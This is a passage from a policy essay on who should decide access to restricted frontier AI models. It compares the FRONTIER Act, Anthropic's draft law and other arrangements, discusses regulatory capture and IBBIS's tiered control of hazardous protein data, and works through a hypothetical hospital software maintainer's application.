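The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of another proposed framework, argues that with only about five leading developers, the government could assess models faster and more independently than a new private industry could. It also warns against letting a company release its model automatically if the tester misses a deadline, because an understaffed agency could then block very few releases.

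Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would do much the same as California's SB 53 for an applicant to a restricted program. It also counts making a model available to a third party as deployment, so a program like Glasswing would generally require a public report. An organisation that the developer refused would still have no right to be given reasons or to appeal.

### Do these proposals protect the companies that support them?

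Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that most regulation worked this way, because companies have more to gain from influencing the rules than any member of the public does. David Sacks accused Amodei's November plan of regulatory capture, and Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has faced such accusations before over its support for regulation. Anthropic also promised in June to back its legislative proposals with substantial funding.

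To avoid burdening smaller competitors, the FRONTIER Act requires verifiers only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. It might even put the largest companies at a slight disadvantage.

Hashim worries that Anthropic's draft was too weak and could stop Congress or the states from passing something stronger. He thinks the company was trying to protect itself from a hostile administration. That motive is understandable, but the draft could still override state laws and let evaluators work without a licence.

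Neither criticism proves that Anthropic is insincere, and its motives matter less than what a law would do. Two useful tests for regulatory capture are whether companies choose their own inspectors and whether officials can tighten the rules without a new law. Anthropic's draft does badly on both. The FRONTIER Act does better, because officials would license the inspectors and write minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks.

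### Six possible arrangements

Most proposals in Congress concern whether a company may release a model at all. Deciding who may use a restricted model requires different arrangements, and the government could combine several of them. The table lists the two versions of a power to block a release separately, and its entries for designs not yet in any bill are estimates.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Standard | Speed | Appeal |
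|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria with outside audit | The company | Criteria it publishes and must follow | Days or weeks | Complaint to an auditor, who can criticise but not reverse a refusal |
| Legal protection for following an approved scheme | The company | Rules that a regulator has approved | Days or weeks | Whatever the regulator makes a condition of protection |
| Independent access body | Experts outside the company | The body's published rules | Weeks | A second panel, if the rules provide one |
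| Power to block a release, FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | At once in an emergency | Hearing, then federal court |
| Power to block a release, Anthropic's draft | A federal court | Imminent risk above a set level of harm | As fast as the court acts | Higher court |
| Full licensing | A government agency, before release | Safety tests set by the agency | Probably months | Depends on the statute |
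| Outright ban | Congress, in advance | Abilities or systems listed in the law | As soon as the law takes effect | Constitutional challenge or a new law |

The smallest change would be for companies to publish their criteria for judging applications. Anthropic already publishes what evidence it wants from applicants, so an auditor could check a sample of its refusals against those requirements. The auditor could also measure how often the company makes mistakes, which nobody outside the company can do now.

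Legal protection would give companies a reason to share more information. In the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, Congress protected companies from some lawsuits, including those under competition law, if they followed set rules when sharing information about cyberattacks. A similar law could let Anthropic and OpenAI warn each other about an applicant with forged documents, so the applicant would gain less by trying both. It could also lead to a shared blacklist. Congress could prevent the worst effects by protecting only companies that tell people they are on the list and let them challenge their entry.

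Full licensing would give the government the most control short of a ban. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would bar developers from releasing a covered model, including an open one, unless they complied with a Department of Energy testing program. Violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. The rule would apply to an open model before anyone could download it, which is its main advantage over a power to switch off hosted models later. But a licence to release a model would not determine who could use it unless the agency also approved users. The agency would then need to judge applications from thousands of security firms, which is very different from testing a few models a year.

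A ban would avoid the problem of choosing users, because nobody would have access. It makes most sense for an ability with little defensive value, such as designing a more contagious disease. It makes less sense for the ability to find software flaws, which defenders also need. Amodei rejects a wider halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might continue. A ban that major countries could verify would weaken that argument, but none exists.

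### How IBBIS controls access to dangerous biological data

An independent body already controls access to some hazardous research. In 2025 the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, began managing access to data and software from a Microsoft project on dangerous proteins.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether customers are asking for parts of a toxin or virus. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins, producing more than 70,000 versions on a computer. These had different sequences but might still work, and the screening software missed many of them. The team helped the software's developers improve it before publishing the work in *Science* in October 2025. The improved software still missed about 3 percent of the versions most likely to work.

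Publishing all the data would have helped other scientists check the work and improve the software, but it might also have helped someone evade screening, so the team gave the sensitive parts to IBBIS. Researchers who want them must provide their identity, affiliation and purpose, and biosecurity experts review the request. The material is grouped into several tiers by how dangerous it is, and approved users sign an agreement that limits how they may use and share it.

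The arrangement also provides for releasing material when the danger has passed, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have published nothing similar for their restricted models. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work. This ties IBBIS to the company whose material it guards, but a single gift gives Microsoft less influence than annual fees would.

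IBBIS has an easier task than a gatekeeper for Mythos would. It manages a fixed collection that interests a fairly small group of specialists, while an AI access body would face many more applicants and models that change every few months. But IBBIS cannot track a file after sending it. A company that hosts a model could keep monitoring users while the outside body decided whom to admit and reviewed disputes.

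### A request from a hospital software maintainer

Suppose Amina leads four programmers who maintain free software for patient records and prescriptions. About 300 hospitals use it, all in Amina's country, which is neither an American ally nor under an arms embargo. After learning of one serious flaw, Amina wants to use a restricted model to search the rest of the code and write exploits to prove which flaws are real. The local security service can compel people to share their passwords.

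This is a hard case because both possible mistakes are serious. If the company refuses, a criminal may find the flaws first and shut down the hospitals. If it agrees, the security service may take over the account and use the model against other targets.

If the company published its criteria and had an outside audit, Amina could read the rules before applying. Under those rules, a law on forced access might count against an applicant, but less so if the model runs in a workspace that can reach only the applicant's own code. If Amina accepted that limit and the company still refused, citing the law, Amina could complain to the auditor.

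The auditor, which reviews refusals twice a year, finds that the company rejected 18 of 20 applicants from similar countries, although 12 of them had accepted all the conditions. The auditor's public report embarrasses the company into applying its own rules. This helps the next applicant, but Amina has lost up to six months, and the auditor cannot order the company to admit anyone.

An independent access body could decide Amina's request individually. Its experts would confirm that her team maintains the software and ask a few of the hospitals whether they depend on it. They might refuse direct access and offer a supervised search instead. The body's staff would then run the model on a copy of the code and send Amina descriptions of the flaws with suggested repairs, but no working exploits. The process could take three weeks, and Amina could appeal a refusal to a second panel.

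The supervised search deals with the danger better than a simple yes or no. The security service could still demand the list of flaws, but it would not get a tool for attacking other systems. The body could reduce the remaining risk by sending a few flaws at a time and waiting for repairs. Because the body would need more staff than an auditor, the search would make sense mainly for disputed cases and for organisations that many people depend on.

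A contract or statute would also have to bind the company to the body's decisions. The company would reasonably want protection from lawsuits if the body approved an applicant over the company's objection and that applicant misused the model. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft would require a company to join such a scheme.

The US government could still stop the search under either design. If the Commerce Department required a licence for Amina's country, the auditor could only report that the company had obeyed the law, and the access body would have to suspend the work. An agreement between the two governments could guarantee notice and a short period to finish work on hospitals. The United States would probably want an exception for emergencies, and Amina's government would have to decide whether to rely on a guarantee with that exception.
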